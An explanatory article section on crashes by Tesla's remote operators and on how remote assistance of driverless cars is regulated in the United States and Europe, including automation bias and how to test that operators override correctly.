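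Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relies on later Electrek reporting, adds two more.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
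| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV beside a narrow gap | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph |

According to Electrek, Tesla recorded a minor injury in the first crash and only property damage in the others. In the July case, the car did not move forward, so the onboard safety monitor asked for help. The operator accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb into the fence.

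The crash reports show that remote drivers have hit stationary objects after taking over, but not how risky the practice is. Companies do not file crash reports about interventions that went well, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision does not indicate how often interventions fail. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be much more alarming than five in 50,000, and Tesla has not disclosed how many takeovers there have been.

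The early reports were also easy to miss. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces Tesla's filing on the barricade crash. The field for the type of driver or operator reads "None", and the automated driving system is listed as engaged, although the narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. Anyone who searched only the operator field would have missed the case. Tesla first entered "Remote" in that field for the Houston crash. According to the page, involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

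These crashes fit the argument for a controller that can block the operator. Such a controller should detect obstacles like a fence or a barricade, and the two cars hit them at speeds below Tesla's limit. Assuming, as before, 1.8 seconds of delay and reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 10.5 m to stop from 10 mph (4.5 m/s) and 1.7 m from 2 mph. Tesla listed limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection, but did not say whether the car can brake for an obstacle while a remote operator is driving. The controller might not have prevented the crash into the tree stump, because the grass may have hidden the stump from both the operator and the car's sensors.

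Waymo has a much more restricted tool for a car stranded in a lane of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 m in that time. The companies reported typical one-way delays ranging from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for data leaving Motional's cars. Tesla, the only one of them whose staff can drive the cars remotely, gave no figure.

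### Rules in the United States

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's staff. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but crash reports don't cover a wrong answer that ends without a crash, like the one in Austin, which cameras on the school bus recorded. California regulates the training of remote operators, and Zoox says its training follows those rules.

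In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published guidance under which remote staff give information or advice and the car alone determines how to carry it out safely. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance against this guidance in 2025. It spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices complied. The wrong answer in Austin came after the audit. An audit of training and procedure can identify a badly run control room, but it does not measure how often agents give wrong answers, even in a well-run one.

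Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would regulate where remote operators may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications operators need and what companies must report. The published outline does not require operators to answer correctly at a minimum rate, although reporting could reveal wrong answers.

### Rules in Europe

European laws go further into the division of authority, but they cover different machines.

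| Rules | What they cover | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, but not road vehicles directly | Not yet for AI built into products |
| German law on autonomous driving | Driverless road vehicles in approved areas | Since July 2021 |
| German ordinance on remote driving | Road vehicles that a person drives from a distance, in approved areas | Since December 2025, for a five-year trial |
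| Swiss ordinance on automated driving | Automated road vehicles, including driverless ones on approved routes | Since March 2025 |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving road vehicles | Passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these provisions that mentions automation bias by name. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. Article 14 does not bind robotaxi companies directly, because vehicles that need EU type approval fall under separate legislation, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In the version adopted in 2024, the article could apply directly to a factory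 robot if AI served as a safety component and the law required an outside body to assess the machine.

Awareness of automation bias may do little, since explaining it to Skitka's students did not reduce their omission errors. The power to override can also be of little use, as it was for the drivers with the strong steering motor. Article 14 would have done little to prevent the mistake in Austin, where the human was free to disagree with the car and did so wrongly.

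Germany's law on driverless vehicles gives humans more authority to stop a vehicle than to move it. A "technical supervisor" must always be able to deactivate the vehicle. The supervisor may also approve or specify a manoeuvre to get it moving again, but the vehicle must check that manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people. This fits the risks, since wrongly moving can do more harm than wrongly stopping, but the check depends on how accurately the vehicle perceives its surroundings.

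Under the German remote-driving ordinance, the remote person is the driver, with a driver's responsibilities. Swiss law allows driverless vehicles only on routes that the authorities have approved, and requires an operator in a control centre to supervise them.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Where nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey. The law on remote driving is separate and less settled. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales found it unclear and advised the government to ban driving from beyond the line of sight without a safety driver on board, unless the company had special permission.

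### Proof that an override works

None of these rules appears to require a company to prove that its operators override correctly. Germany requires evidence that the vehicle has the necessary functions, including the one that refuses dangerous manoeuvres. Licences and training requirements show that an operator is qualified. The British standard comes closest because it compares the safety of the whole service with that of a careful driver, and a wrong answer from a control room could make the service fall short. But it sets no separate test for operators.

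Such a test would have to report both the share of real obstacles that operators wrongly clear and the share of false ones that they correctly clear. Companies may already hold much of the data. Waymo checks its agents' answers and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake, so it must have some record of how often they are wrong, but it has not published a figure.
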